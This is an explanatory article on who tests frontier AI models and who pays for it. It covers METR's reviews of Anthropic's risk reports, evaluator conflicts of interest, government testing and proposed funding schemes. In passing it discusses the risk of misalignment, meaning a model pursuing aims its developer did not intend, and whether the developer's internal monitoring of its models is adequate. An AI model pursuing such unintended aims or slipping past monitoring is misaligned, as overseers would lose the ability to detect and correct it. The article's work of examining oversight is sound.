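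Academics who test a public model without a contract don't need the developer's approval to publish, but they may break the model's terms of use if, for example, they try to make it give dangerous answers. In Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), researchers called for legal "safe harbours" for outside evaluators, similar to those in software security.

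### Evidence that only the developer holds

Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published in August 2026, includes a section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

On October 20, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's risk rating was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

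An outsider with an API account and a large token budget can measure a released model's capabilities, but would need Anthropic's records to judge how well the company monitors its models internally. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A tester without access to these examples could easily have reached too favourable a conclusion, even with 100,000 accelerators.

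METR had found a similar problem in the previous risk report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from AI systems automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with vague questions, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

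In both reviews, METR based its agreement largely on what the models could not yet do. That argument will weaken as models improve, so evidence about safeguards and monitoring will become more important. Safeguards and monitoring are much harder for outsiders to test than a model's abilities.

Giving METR access solves only part of the problem, because METR's readers still can't see the withheld examples. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, like data on compute and training. The first reason is strong for details of a security weakness but weaker for compute figures, which can also help outsiders judge claims about efficiency, as METR's November study of Anthropic's research showed.

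Comparing several companies could make such assessments easier to interpret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. This statement lets readers tell minor redactions from ones that affect the result, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

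### Commercial and government testers

Commercial evaluators can pay for tests if they find customers or investors. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round, according to CNBC. It can test public models as an ordinary customer, so it doesn't need a special agreement with their developers.

Accenture depends much more on the developer. Anthropic pays Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to work inside Anthropic and test its models and safeguards. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict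 of interest. Faculty's experts may still do careful work, but an unfavourable report could put Accenture's income from both arrangements at risk. Anthropic also reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

Governments have focused more on the money that outside testing companies could save them than on those companies' conflicts of interest. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to test models on its behalf. Scale argued in FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money on their own testing infrastructure and would still struggle to meet demand. But Scale's main business was supplying training data to AI developers. Its chief executive at the time, Alexandr Wang, now leads AI at Meta, whose models an evaluator might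 have to test.

Government institutes have better access to unreleased models than most other testers, though they may not have a legal right to it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 that let the US institute test new models before and after release. Three months later, the institute and its British counterpart, AISI, published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lack of money or chips doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for AISI, since its study of token budgets included almost 24,000 attempts in the main experiment alone.

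The Trump administration has prepared a framework for reviewing security risks in frontier models before release, but according to AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, only the participating companies know the details. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test for cyberattacks could help attackers. But if even the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell what a passing result means.

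### Who should pay for independent testing?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators, so that no developer hires its own. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to move to a different developer after a set period. The paper cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and overlooked signs of fraud.

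The fund's size would depend on which spending the levy applied to. The five hyperscalers' capital spending may total $764 billion in 2026, and a 0.05% levy on that would raise about $380 million. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so this levy would fall mainly on the companies that own the data centres they use. A levy at the same rate on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own compute spending, roughly $90 billion a year, would raise $45 million, enough for about 90 tests at $500,000 each.

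A fund would make it harder for a developer to punish an evaluator financially, but the developer could still refuse to give that evaluator access. Companies that pay voluntarily could also leave the fund if they disliked its decisions. Rotating evaluators regularly means they lose access just as they have learned how a company's systems work.

Another approach is for the government to license evaluators. The nonprofit Fathom proposes "independent verification organisations", which would check whether companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, includes them, and California has passed two laws to set up a framework and a register of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for income and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence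 alone may not prevent this if developers can choose among licensed evaluators and pay them directly, because the most lenient ones could still get the most work.

Legal requirements would give evaluators more bargaining power. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But a compliance audit checks whether a company meets its obligations, which may not include rerunning its benchmarks. The Illinois law also has the developer commission the audit, so it alone does not solve the problem of who pays.

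Some supporters hope that insurance will create demand for testing without direct public funding. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't assess catastrophic AI risks well without a trusted outside evaluation. If they offered lower premiums to companies that passed one, developers would have a financial reason to cooperate. Koivula and Tlaie see a difficulty with this approach because a serious AI failure, unlike a typical car accident, could affect many customers or countries at once. They argue that it also needs clear liability laws, because a company has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't have to pay for.

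METR relies mainly on donations, which avoid direct payment by developers but can be unpredictable. Its income has risen during intense public concern about AI, and donors may lose interest when that concern fades. A government could provide steadier funding, though a future administration could cut it or pressure evaluators for political reasons.

A more basic objection, made in the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, is that outside evaluation by groups such as METR, Apollo Research and AISI may help AI companies more than it restrains them. A favourable review can reassure the public and governments even when the evaluator had limited time and access. Evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic was free to continue as before. Better funding will make reports more informative, but it may not change what developers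 do unless a regulator, insurer or customer acts on the results.
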